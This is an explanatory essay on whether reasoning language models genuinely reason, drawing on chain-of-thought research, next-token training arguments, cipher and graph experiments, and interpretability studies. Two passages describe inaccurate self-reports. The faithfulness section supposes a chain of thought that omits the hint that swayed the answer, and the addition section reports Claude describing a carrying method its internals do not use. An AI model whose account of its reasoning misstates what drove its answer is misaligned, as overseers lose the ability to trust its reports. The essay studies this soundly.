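# Do reasoning models solve problems, or only optimise the next token?

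## What is in dispute when people ask whether these models reason?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long series of intermediate steps before it gives its answer. OpenAI released the first in September 2024, and these models have since solved mathematics and programming problems that earlier language models could not. Researchers disagree about what this shows. Some think the models work problems out. Others think the models have learned from many examples to produce text that looks like working-out, and that this text leads to right answers often enough to be useful without any reasoning behind it. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about what "reasoning" means, and the two are hard to separate without knowing what a model does when it answers a question.

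### How a language model produces an answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, each of them a word or a piece of a word. Given some text, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary: how likely that token is to come next. One such run of the network is a forward pass. A simple routine then picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities (engineers call the random draw sampling), and adds it to the end of the text. The network runs again on the longer text, and so on until the answer is complete. An answer of 500 tokens takes 500 forward passes. In symbols, each pass supplies

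$$p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{t-L}, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the next token, $L$ is the largest number of earlier tokens the model can take in, and $\theta$ stands for the parameters, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts.

The models are first trained to predict the next token. Developers run the network over a huge body of human text and adjust its parameters so that it gives high probability to each token that actually comes next. A model trained only this way is called a base model.

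Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, points out that in the token-by-token loop it makes no difference whether the user or the model wrote a given word. Suppose the routine always takes the most probable token, and "sat" is the most probable token after "The cat". Then the resulting text is the same whether a user types "The cat" or "The cat sat". Each forward pass depends only on the text so far, so whatever a model writes becomes input to every pass that follows.

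That matters even for a very small sum. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave the example of a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 to make lunch and bought 6 more. Asked how many apples it had now, the model gave the wrong answer, 27, when it answered at once. When it wrote out the steps, it wrote 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. The model had no written working to draw on when it answered directly, but with the steps, the text already contained "3 + 6 = 9" before the final answer, so the last step was little more than copying.

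### From a prompting trick to a training method

Wei and colleagues, who worked at Google, named the intermediate text a chain of thought. The name is still used, though it does not imply that the model is thinking. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, objects to it because it suggests otherwise. A forerunner of the idea was the "scratchpads" of Nye and colleagues, where a model writes down intermediate computations, mostly while tracing what a computer program does. Huang and Chang describe scratchpads in their survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022).

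Chain-of-thought prompting, introduced in 2022, changes the prompt and leaves the model as it is. Wei and colleagues put eight solved problems before the question, with the steps of each solution written out by hand, and the model then wrote out steps for its own answer. Their best-known result is on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems. PaLM 540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, solved 17.9% of them when the examples showed only answers and 56.9% when the examples showed steps. The smallest models did not improve. The 8-billion-parameter version of PaLM went from 4.9% to 4.1%, and small models in general wrote fluent but illogical steps.

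A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that the solved examples were not essential. They added the same sentence, "Let's think step by step", after each question and let the model write. Then they fed the question and the model's text back to it, followed by "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and took the number that came out. This raised the accuracy of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time, from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. Eight solved examples still did somewhat better, at 48.7%. The added sentence contains no information about arithmetic, so most of what produced the gain must have been in the model already.

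OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced o1, a model that writes a long chain of thought without being told to. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and a reward signal makes the successful tries more likely in future. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, called it one way of extending the "think step by step" trick, which is fair but leaves out how large the gains were. On the 2024 AIME, an exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o averaged 12% and o1 averaged 74% with a single attempt at each problem. Accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each problem. OpenAI also remarked that the leading models now did too well on GSM8K for the test to be useful in comparing them.

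OpenAI also decided to hide the raw chain of thought from users and show them a model-written summary instead. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have since adopted the same policy, according to Quanta Magazine's July 2026 essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* This has shaped the debate, because outside researchers can do their most detailed work only on models whose full chain of thought they can read.

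The Chinese company DeepSeek released such a model in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two systems, R1-Zero and R1. For R1-Zero, the developers applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, with no human solutions to imitate. They rewarded correct final answers and the use of markers separating reasoning from answer, but did not constrain the content of the reasoning. During training, the average AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% and the responses grew longer. The text was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, the version meant for general use, DeepSeek added readable examples and a reward for keeping to one language. The language reward made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance.

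*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the usual name for this kind of training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model samples solutions to a problem, a program checks each final answer, and the training update makes the solutions that passed more probable. After this training, a reasoning model still writes one token at a time, but different tokens get high probability.

### Three things "reasoning" can mean

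Existing definitions of reasoning are not much help. Højer reviewed the ones that researchers in the field use and found the meaning "not clear at all". Huang and Chang's survey, for instance, defines reasoning as logical and systematic thinking, but then also allows an informal kind based on intuition and experience. Højer argues that, in practice, the word now describes the format of a model's output rather than a logical process. Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, treated reasoning as an umbrella term in a column for *Science*, which the blog post *What's going on inside so-called "reasoning model" LLMs* (2025) quotes at length. She wrote that people solve problems with memorised steps, rules of thumb and analogies to past cases, and only sometimes with genuine deduction.

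The common charge that the models "only match patterns" does not by itself settle whether they reason. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) makes the charge by comparing a language model to a student who has seen many example solutions and handles a new problem in the same format without understanding it. But *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that people also rely on pattern matching for everyday questions of cause and effect, and that it suits those questions better than abstract models do. If that is right, showing that a model matches patterns is not enough to show that it falls short of what people do in the same situation. Critics need to specify which feature of reasoning they think is missing, and experiments can test three candidates.

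In the plainest sense, reasoning means linking steps that follow from one another until they reach a sound conclusion. A model can give the right answer without doing this. Wei and colleagues report a problem in which 36 penguins are sunbathing, a third go for a swim, and another third go into a cave to eat. The problem asks how many are left. The model worked out that 12 went swimming and 12 went into the cave, then gave 12 as the answer. That is correct, but the model never subtracted anything. Testing for this kind of reasoning therefore means using problems the model has not met before, and checking both that the steps are correct (trace validity) and that the answer depends on them. A few clear successes are strong evidence, since the claim is only that the model can reason this way. *The rise of reasoning machines* makes this point against researchers who infer from failures on hard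 problems that language models cannot reason: "Showing individual failures cannot be a proof of absence."

Failures count for much more if reasoning means applying a procedure reliably. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told Quanta Magazine that this is what one wants from an AI system whether or not one calls it reasoning. The evidence would come from changing a problem in ways that leave its logic alone, or making it longer, and watching whether the answers stay right. Højer puts the idea in a formula. Let $x$ be a question and $t(x)$ the same question after a change that preserves its logic, such as new names for the people in it. Then the model should satisfy

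$$V\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x),\; p_\theta(\cdot \mid t(x))\big) \le \varepsilon$$

for some small $\varepsilon$. Here $V$ is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of outcomes; it is 0 when they agree completely and 1 when they have nothing in common. Højer adds a condition for rules of inference: if $y$ follows from $x$ by a given rule, the model should give $y$ a probability of at least $1-\delta$, with $\delta$ small. Taken literally that is too strict, because one conclusion can have several wordings and they cannot all have a probability near one. Comparing final answers is the more practical test.

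Højer does not think passing would prove much. Good scores would show that the model's probabilities are stable, but he would still prefer to call the process "inference". On that view, no test of a model's answers could establish that it reasons, so the argument is about vocabulary. Linzen's version has the advantage that test results could prove someone wrong.

The most demanding meaning of reasoning is reaching conclusions that the training data did not contain. Nearly any long multiplication meets this standard trivially. Nobody has written down the product of two thirty-digit numbers picked at random, but getting it right only shows command of an old method. The student in the comparison above also produces new answers. For a stronger test, experts would have to accept the result as new, and nobody could trace the approach to a close precedent in the literature. Such tracing is difficult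 when developers do not publish their training data. Open problems help, since their solutions were presumably not in the training text, and Quanta Magazine reports that a general-purpose OpenAI model solved a famous one in May 2026. Solving an open problem produces a new answer, but it does not establish how much of the method was new.

A system can reason in one of these senses but not another. A pocket calculator applies its procedures reliably but never produces a surprising result, while good mathematicians prove new theorems but make arithmetic mistakes. Someone who says "the models reason" because of the OpenAI proof and someone who denies it after watching a model fail at a long puzzle may both have their facts right.

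### What both sides accept, and where they part

Quanta Magazine asked Mitchell what researchers know about AI reasoning. She said that reasoning models are more accurate than ordinary language models on reasoning tasks. She added that the text these models write does not necessarily reflect what goes on inside them, and that much of it is not useful and can be removed.

Hardly anyone disputes that the models solve problems. Kambhampati, one of the field's most persistent critics, has a working hypothesis that they do so by "approximate retrieval", stitching an answer together from material close to their training data. He also said "We are in wondrous times" when asked about the OpenAI proof. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI is impatient with the critical papers and says that one well-known set of negative results, from researchers at Apple, came from a quirk of models now obsolete. The two men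 disagree about why the method works. The researchers the magazine spoke to, including critics, granted that failures of small, open models may not carry over to the strongest commercial ones. But this doesn't show that the commercial models reason, because their inner workings are trade secrets.

The remaining dispute involves several questions, most of which can be illustrated with the problem about the cafeteria's apples. One is whether the model's initial training, which rewarded only predicting text, confines it to imitation, or whether the best way to predict what follows "3 + 6 =" is to add. Another is whether the model calculates the answer or recalls it, and researchers can look for signs of either inside the network. A third is why writing the steps down helps. The model might benefit from the extra forward passes, from having the 3 on the page to refer back to, or from the text's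 resemblance to a textbook solution, which might make a right answer more likely to come next.

Mitchell's word "faithful" covers two further questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the answer causally depends on the written steps. Suppose an experimenter changes a "3" in the model's steps to a "5" and lets it carry on. If the answer changes from 9 to 11, it depends on the written steps; if it stays at 9, the model reached it some other way. The second question is whether the text discloses what influenced the answer. Suppose the question includes a remark that the teacher thinks the answer is 12, and this leads the model to answer 12, which is wrong, after a page of arithmetic that never mentions the teacher. The text then leaves out what influenced the answer. A chain of thought can do well on one count and badly on the other. In this example, the arithmetic may really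 have led to the 12, but the reader can't learn from it why the arithmetic went wrong.

People also dispute whether reinforcement learning enables a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. A base model might solve the apple problem in one attempt out of fifty, and training might raise that to fifty out of fifty. That would make the model more useful, but it could already find the solution before training. Another question is whether the skill carries over when the apples become pears, when the problem includes an irrelevant detail such as the cook's age, or when the cafeteria makes two hundred purchases instead of one.

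The remaining question is whether such a system can originate ideas by forming a hypothesis about the world that nobody has put forward and testing it, even if it contradicts the accepted view. A model could get every exercise like the one about the cafeteria's apples right and still be unable to do this. This ability is also harder to test, because there is no answer key for a new idea.

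## Does training on next-token prediction rule out reasoning?

Some people deny that language models reason without looking at a single answer. They think the training settles the matter, and their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Training adjusts a language model to minimise the negative log-probability of each next token.
2. That rewards plausible text, whether or not the text is true.
3. So what the model does is imitate the reasoning in its training texts. It does not reason.

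Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, give a recent version. The three work in physics and computer science at Kenyan universities, and they start from the loss, the number that training tries to make as small as possible:

$$-\log p_\theta(x_1)\;-\;\log p_\theta(x_2 \mid x_1)\;-\;\cdots\;-\;\log p_\theta(x_T \mid x_1,\dots,x_{T-1})$$

That is the loss for a single text of $T$ tokens, and training minimises the average over all the training texts. The lower the probability the model gave to the actual next token, the more that token adds to the loss. A probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. The loss doesn't depend on whether the text is true, so a popular mistake can end up with a higher probability than a correct statement that few people write down.

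Kimuya and colleagues hold that a model cannot plan or backtrack within a forward pass, and that "Any appearance of such reasoning is a recapitulation of patterns in the training data". From this they derive a "novelty horizon". Tasks lie beyond this horizon if they require extrapolation outside the range of the training data, causal reasoning that the learned correlations don't contain, or information more recent than the training data.

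To test the idea, a language model was asked for data from an electrical experiment, a short circuit in which diodes limit the voltage. The model wrote a script to generate the numbers, once from basic circuit values and once from a full description of the procedure. The results fitted Ohm's law far too well for real measurements. Real instruments measure voltage and current separately, each with its own noise, and in the real experiment the typical mismatch with Ohm's law was about 0.006 ohms. In the generated data it was about $5\times10^{-17}$ ohms, which is rounding error. The data from the full description also stayed below 0.3 volts, where the diodes' effect on the circuit doesn't show.

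This is a good reason not to let a language model invent measurements, but it is weak evidence for the argument above. The model had no circuit to measure, and nobody can work out an instrument's actual readings by reasoning alone, though a careful physicist would at least have added separate noise to the two quantities. The experiment also didn't compare the model with one trained on a different objective, so it can't show that the objective caused the failure. The claim about recapitulated patterns is a deduction from the architecture and the loss, so it needs to be checked as a deduction.

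### What one token at a time can express

Part of the argument's appeal comes from the picture of a machine producing one word after another, with no idea where the sentence is going. But the one-word-at-a-time format is no restriction on what the machine can produce. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of any response $r_1,\dots,r_n$ to a prompt $p$ is a product of next-token probabilities:

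$$P(r_1,\dots,r_n \mid p)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(r_i \mid p, r_1,\dots,r_{i-1})$$

Consider a mathematician who answers a question with one of two proofs, each half of the time. One proof begins with "Suppose" and the other with "Let". A next-token predictor can give each of those words a probability of one half, then give every later token of the chosen proof a probability of one. It will produce the same two proofs equally often. Its probabilities can reflect the result of the mathematician's planning, however long that planning took.

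Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, call the chain-rule argument the most tempting defence of next-token prediction, but they don't think it is enough. The chain rule guarantees that a suitable predictor exists, but not that a network of a given size can compute its probabilities or that training will find it. Theorists have closed part of that gap. According to *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (2023), even simple next-token predictors can learn virtually any function of interest, given suitable data, which for complicated tasks means data with the intermediate steps written out. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) shows that minimising the next-token loss yields models whose text can't be distinguished from the training text by statistical tests with limited computing power.

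A better-known objection is that small errors pile up. If a model gets each token wrong with probability $\epsilon$, it gets all $n$ tokens of a response right with probability $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With an error rate of 1% and 200 tokens, the chance of at least one mistake is over 86%. The arithmetic is correct, but the objection holds only if a wrong token can never be corrected. Bachmann and Nagarajan reply that a program could check the model's output and go back when it finds an error. A model can also correct its own errors, for example by writing "that can't be right" and redoing a step.

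### From the reward to the method

The second premise is only half true. The loss rewards predicting whatever the training texts contain. Most people who write "3 + 6 =" follow it with 9, so the predictor with the lowest loss does too. If many writers share a misconception, the loss rewards repeating it. The premise therefore helps predict that errors will occur where the most plausible text is false. The first premise is also incomplete for reasoning models, because their later training rewards answers that pass an automatic check.

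The bigger problem with claiming that next-token training rules out reasoning is that it infers a model's method from its training objective. The loss function scores the network's outputs, however the network produces them. *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that "next-token prediction" describes the task the models solve, not the algorithm they use to solve it. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) adds that anyone who insists on the most reductive description could equally well call the models "number crunchers", which is true but explains nothing about their language.

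Rewarding a result can produce a real ability if the ability is a good way to get the result. Clark's nutcracker, a bird that buries thousands of seeds and digs them up months later, is an example. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023), which argues that the training objective matters a great deal, cites a finding that nutcrackers do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which rely less on buried seeds. Natural selection favoured the nutcrackers' memory only because it helped them find food, and we still accept that their memory is real. Whether next-token training produced reasoning in language models in a similar way is an empirical question that the loss function alone can't settle.

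Defenders of the models have the same problem, since good answers don't prove reasoning either. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now called "Blockhead", that holds a conversation as well as any adult. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes it, a large team of researchers has prepared a good reply to everything a questioner might say, and the machine looks the reply up. Hardly anyone would call this machine intelligent. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

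A language model can't be a pure Blockhead, because the lookup table would be too big. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) notes that such a table is finite but grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) calculates that a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10{,}000^{100} = 10^{400}$ conversations of 100 words, while the observable universe has about $10^{80}$ atoms. A table also can't answer questions outside its entries, just as a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 doesn't give the answer to 13 × 13. So if a model gives correct answers across a range of questions far larger than it could store, it must be computing something.

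A network can predict the next token well without using the method a textbook would recommend. It could store many answers, fill the gaps with rules of thumb, and do well on any test whose questions resemble the stored ones. Researchers can check for this by looking at which questions it gets wrong.

### Marks that the training leaves

McCoy and colleagues tried to predict those errors from the training objective. They reasoned that if predicting internet text had shaped the models, the models should do worse when the correct answer is an unlikely piece of text, even on tasks where the correct answer doesn't depend on how likely the text is.

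Decoding a shift cipher is a task of this kind. The cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, so with a shift of 13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". Decoding a message means moving each letter back by the same number, whatever the message says. The researchers took 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?", then swapped in unlikely words and shuffled the order to make sentences like "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?". GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences and 13% of the altered ones.

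McCoy and colleagues explain the gap with Bayes' rule. The most probable output, given the input, is the one that maximises

$$P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\,P(\text{output})$$

The first factor measures how well a candidate answer fits the coded message, and the second measures how common the answer is in English. If the model had learned the cipher perfectly, only one candidate would fit and the second factor would make no difference. A model that has learned it imperfectly is left with several candidates, and the second factor makes it more likely to choose one that is common in English.

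How common the task is mattered even more. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. A shift of 2 is rare in web text but no harder than a shift of 3, which Julius Caesar made famous. GPT-4 also put lists of words into alphabetical order 80% of the time, but into reverse alphabetical order only 32% of the time. It sorted numbers about equally well in ascending and descending order (82% and 80%), which appear about equally often in web text, so working backwards does not seem to be harder in itself.

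These prompts asked for the answer without encouraging the model to write out steps. McCoy and colleagues claimed that some cases are harder for language models than others, but stated that they were not claiming the models are incapable of the hard ones.

That caution was justified. A year later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on a preview version of o1. GPT-4 had correctly formed acronyms from the second letters of a list of words only 3% of the time, while the o1 preview got 99.9% right. But o1 still did better on shift ciphers when the answer was more probable, with accuracy ranging from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also used more tokens on improbable answers, and it used far more on second-letter acronyms than on ordinary ones, though it got nearly all of both kinds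 of acronym right. When the researchers made sorting harder by using only words that begin with "i", the advantage of alphabetical over reverse order came back.

These figures are now old, and the later evidence is patchy. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o got 36% of natural strings and 20% of random ones exactly right at a shift of 12. *Strategy-Induct* (2026), which tests a way of generating better instructions for models, reports bigger gains on the less common shifts, which would make sense if models still made more errors on them. The reasoning models it tests are weaker ones, such as o3-mini at its low setting. Neither paper measures the effect in the strongest models of 2026. A model that can run a short program to decode the cipher may not show the effect at all.

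### A task where the model learns the wrong lesson

The models in the cipher tests had learned a procedure, but imperfectly. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a simple task whose procedure models fail to learn through next-token training.

In one task, points are arranged in a star, with a centre and five arms of four points each. Every point has a random number. The model receives a shuffled list of all the connections, along with the numbers at the centre and at the tip of one arm. It has to write the path from the centre to that tip, such as 12, 45, 8, 93, 60. The easy way to find this path is to work backwards from the tip. Only one connection leads to 60, and it comes from 93. Only one leads to 93, and so on back to the centre.

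During training, however, the model sees the correct path so far at each position, rather than its own output, and has to predict the next number. This method is called teacher forcing. Given "12, 45, 8", the model only needs to find the connection that starts with 8 and copy the number at the other end, so it can ignore the tip. This trick works everywhere except at the first step, because five connections start at 12 and only the tip determines which one is right. Bachmann and Nagarajan call the trick the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its trainer.

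Once the model has learned to copy, it learns nothing more from the later numbers. It still has to learn the first step, which requires the complete search back from the tip, here three lookups. If there were ten possible operations for each lookup, there would be a thousand combinations. Getting only two of the three lookups right does no better than chance, so training has no partial success to build on. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the length of the arms.

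The experimental results matched this analysis. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several networks on 200,000 of these graphs, including GPT-2 Large, an older OpenAI model, and Mamba, which has a different architecture. On new graphs of the same shape, the networks were right about as often as if they had chosen an arm at random, which for five arms is one time in five. When given a randomly chosen first step, they nearly always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the target. Their wrong answers therefore came from the first step, not from errors accumulating over a long answer.

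Several changes to the training at least partly remove the failure. The simplest is to write the path backwards. Starting from 60, the network can find each next number with a single lookup, and even small networks trained from scratch learned the task. Another change is to replace the correct path with meaningless filler tokens during training, so that the network has nothing to copy from. This worked on some of the easier graphs, but on most of them the networks could not fit the training examples.

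Later methods train the model to look further ahead. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) adds a second training objective, predicting the order in which tokens will appear. On the star with five arms of length five, this was the only one of six training methods to reach perfect accuracy on new graphs. Training a model to predict four tokens at once did not achieve this. *Multi-Token Prediction Needs Registers* (2025) inserts extra tokens during training that must predict text further ahead. GPT-2 Large trained this way solved stars of various sizes.

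Researchers still discuss what goes wrong. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) attributes the failure to the training process, because the same kind of network can learn the solution after a simple change to the objective. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) agrees that such networks can express the solution, but leaves open whether they could ever learn it by teacher forcing.

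The backwards path is the most informative remedy, because it keeps next-token prediction and changes only the order of the text. A model that wrote out the route back from the tip as working before giving its answer would avoid the trap in the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan make this point too, though they don't see how to supply such working for a task like writing a novel. Written working can also introduce a bias. *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (2025) trained small models on shortest-path problems with the solution steps included, and the models learned inefficient steps more readily than efficient ones.

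### From error patterns to mechanism

The training objective is a good guide to where a language model will make mistakes. From the objective alone, we could expect mistakes when the right answer looks odd or when the task is a rare variant of a common one. The star graphs are an example of another difficult case, in which the first word of an answer depends on something that comes much later.

But these mistakes are compatible with a model that follows a procedure badly. In one of the cipher tests, the correct answer was "Sorry, Annathon writes to our Copyright Users." GPT-4 wrote "Sorry, Annabeth writes to our Prophetic Users." Five of the seven words are right, and both wrong words have the right number of letters. GPT-4 seems to have decoded the message imperfectly and filled the gaps with more familiar words. With the rare shift of 8, it turned "But this time, there may also be another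 reason" into "Say what you, think and then be silent", which has little in common with the message beyond rough word lengths. Two sentences don't prove much, but they suggest that GPT-4 had part of a procedure for the first cipher and almost none for the second.

The star graphs are clearer evidence that the training objective doesn't determine the method a network learns. A network trained on forward paths copies and guesses, while the same kind of network, trained with the same loss on the same paths in reverse, finds its way to the centre. Researchers have to examine a network itself to find out which method it has learned, and in some models they have found signs of planning ahead.

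## What happens inside the model before it answers?

Developers can read every number inside their own network, but the numbers are hard to interpret because a single forward pass involves billions of multiplications, none of which is labelled.

The network is a stack of layers that run one after another. For every token in the text, it keeps a long list of numbers called activations, and each layer updates these lists. One part of a layer, called attention, copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. Another part consists of units called neurons, which process one token's activations at a time. Most neurons respond to several unrelated things rather than to a single idea, such as Texas.

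### Following one answer through the network

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a way around this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Their method, which the companion paper *Circuit Tracing* sets out in full, goes like this:

1. Build a substitute. The researchers train extra units to imitate Claude's neurons, 30 million of them, of which only a few are active at a time. They call these units features. A feature often responds to one recognisable thing, such as a word, a rhyme or a US state, and the researchers label it by reading passages of text that activate it.
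2. Draw a graph. For one prompt, they calculate how strongly each active feature pushes later features, and the answer, up or down. They drop the weak connections and group similar features by hand. The result is an attribution graph.
3. Intervene. The graph describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers go back to Claude, suppress or boost a group of features in the middle of a forward pass, and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

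Their simplest case is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completes with "Austin". Claude might reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, the word "capital" activates features that favour naming a capital, and both groups make "Austin" more likely. Interventions supported this account. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Claude completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

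They then ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features stood for California. In the original prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones, and Claude answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain that, because the prompt still mentioned Dallas. But the graph also contained direct connections from Dallas to Austin that bypass Texas and run alongside the two-step route.

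Researchers gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. This surprised the researchers, who had expected Claude to improvise until the last word and only then look for a rhyme. The "rabbit" features also helped to produce the word "like", which prepares for the comparison. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude wrote a line that led up to "habit".

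Lindsey and colleagues injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 other poems, and Claude ended the line with the injected word 70% of the time. In the original poem, the same kind of intervention at any other token had no effect. These results are a counterexample to the claim by Kimuya and colleagues that a model cannot plan within a forward pass, although the plan reaches only to the end of the line. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, Claude may not have planned, or the substitute model used to study it may have had no features for the planned words.

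These cases are the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe the published cases as "existence proofs" and a biased sample. Even a good graph is incomplete, because the substitute model doesn't match Claude exactly, and each graph includes terms for the mismatch that nobody can interpret. The method also takes attention as given, so it can show that information about Dallas reached the end of the prompt, but not why Claude fetched that information rather than something else.

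### Intermediate results that never reach the page

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for steps like "Texas" with a cheaper tool, on later Claude models. They wanted to know which words a model is ready to say at a given moment, whether or not it ever says them. Suppose someone nudges the activations at one layer. The nudge passes through the remaining layers and makes some words more likely, either immediately or later in the text. Its effect depends on the prompt, so the researchers averaged it over a thousand prompts:

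$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ stands for the activations at layer $\ell$ for token $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ for those at the last layer, for the same token or a later one. A table of derivatives like this is called a Jacobian, so the tool is called the Jacobian lens. The researchers multiply a layer's activations by $J_\ell$ and then apply the model's own last step, which turns activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens form a short list of words for each layer.

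For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list at intermediate layers includes "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped only the part of the activations that represents "spider" for the part that represents "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

The researchers repeated this kind of swap on 50 two-step factual questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the answer that fits the new intermediate step in 54% of trials, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 each did so in 70%. The model seems to represent "spider" before "8", because swapping the animals takes effect earlier than swapping the answers directly, by about 17% of the network's depth. If the animal swap worked only because the activations for "spider" already contained a trace of "8", both swaps should work at the same layers.

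The lens reads only a small part of the activations, so the researchers tested whether that part matters most to the answer. Without using the lens, they derived a pattern for each intermediate step by averaging the activations over many prompts that imply it. Only 10–15% of the variation in this pattern lay in the part the lens can read. Swapping that part alone changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the rest did so on 28%, and on only 6% when the researchers held the readable part fixed.

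Opus 4.5 showed a longer chain. Given "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", it answered 49 without writing any steps. In the lens, 21 reached the top of the list about 71% of the way through the layers, 42 followed a little later, and 49 reached the top only in the final layers, which is the order in which a person would work out the sum. Further interventions confirmed that the calculation depended on these results at those depths.

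A model does much of its work without using this small store of words. In one test, the researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside the model. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. The researchers also removed the ten most active words at each token, except words the model was about to say. In the heaviest version of this test, accuracy on two-step questions fell to almost zero, while scores on multiple-choice knowledge tests barely fell.

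The "workspace" in the paper's title comes from a theory of the brain in which a few items at a time become available to many specialised processes. The swaps show that the models compute unwritten steps and use them, whether or not this comparison holds. The tool can only identify ideas that have a single-token name, and at some layers its list makes no sense to a human reader. Outsiders cannot access Claude's internals to repeat the experiments, but *J-Space*, an explainer on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model.

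### How a model adds

Questions about spiders and state capitals involve looking up facts. Addition is a better test of whether a model has a procedure, because no model can store every sum.

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Two calculations run in parallel. In the approximate one, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. In the other, which uses only the last digits, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. Claude combines the two results and writes 95.

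When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. Nothing in the graph corresponds to carrying. Lindsey and colleagues' explanation is that Claude learned to describe addition from explanations in its training text, and learned to do addition separately, through whatever adjustments to the network produced right answers.

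Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had already found something similar in four open models, but drew a less favourable conclusion. They mainly studied Llama 3 8B, a base model from Meta, with "226 − 68 =" as their running example. They swapped activations between prompts to find the neurons that affected the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for correct arithmetic. One of these becomes active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to different patterns, such as an even first number. Each neuron slightly raises the score of the correct answer, 158, and together they make it the most probable.

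A program sorted these neurons by the pattern each one responds to, and 91% fitted a pattern that Nikankin and colleagues had defined. The researchers then switched off one type of neuron at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on sums that matched the pattern, and by less on other sums. They concluded that the models rely on a "bag of heuristics", a collection of narrow rules that together usually produce the right number, rather than on memorised sums or a robust algorithm.

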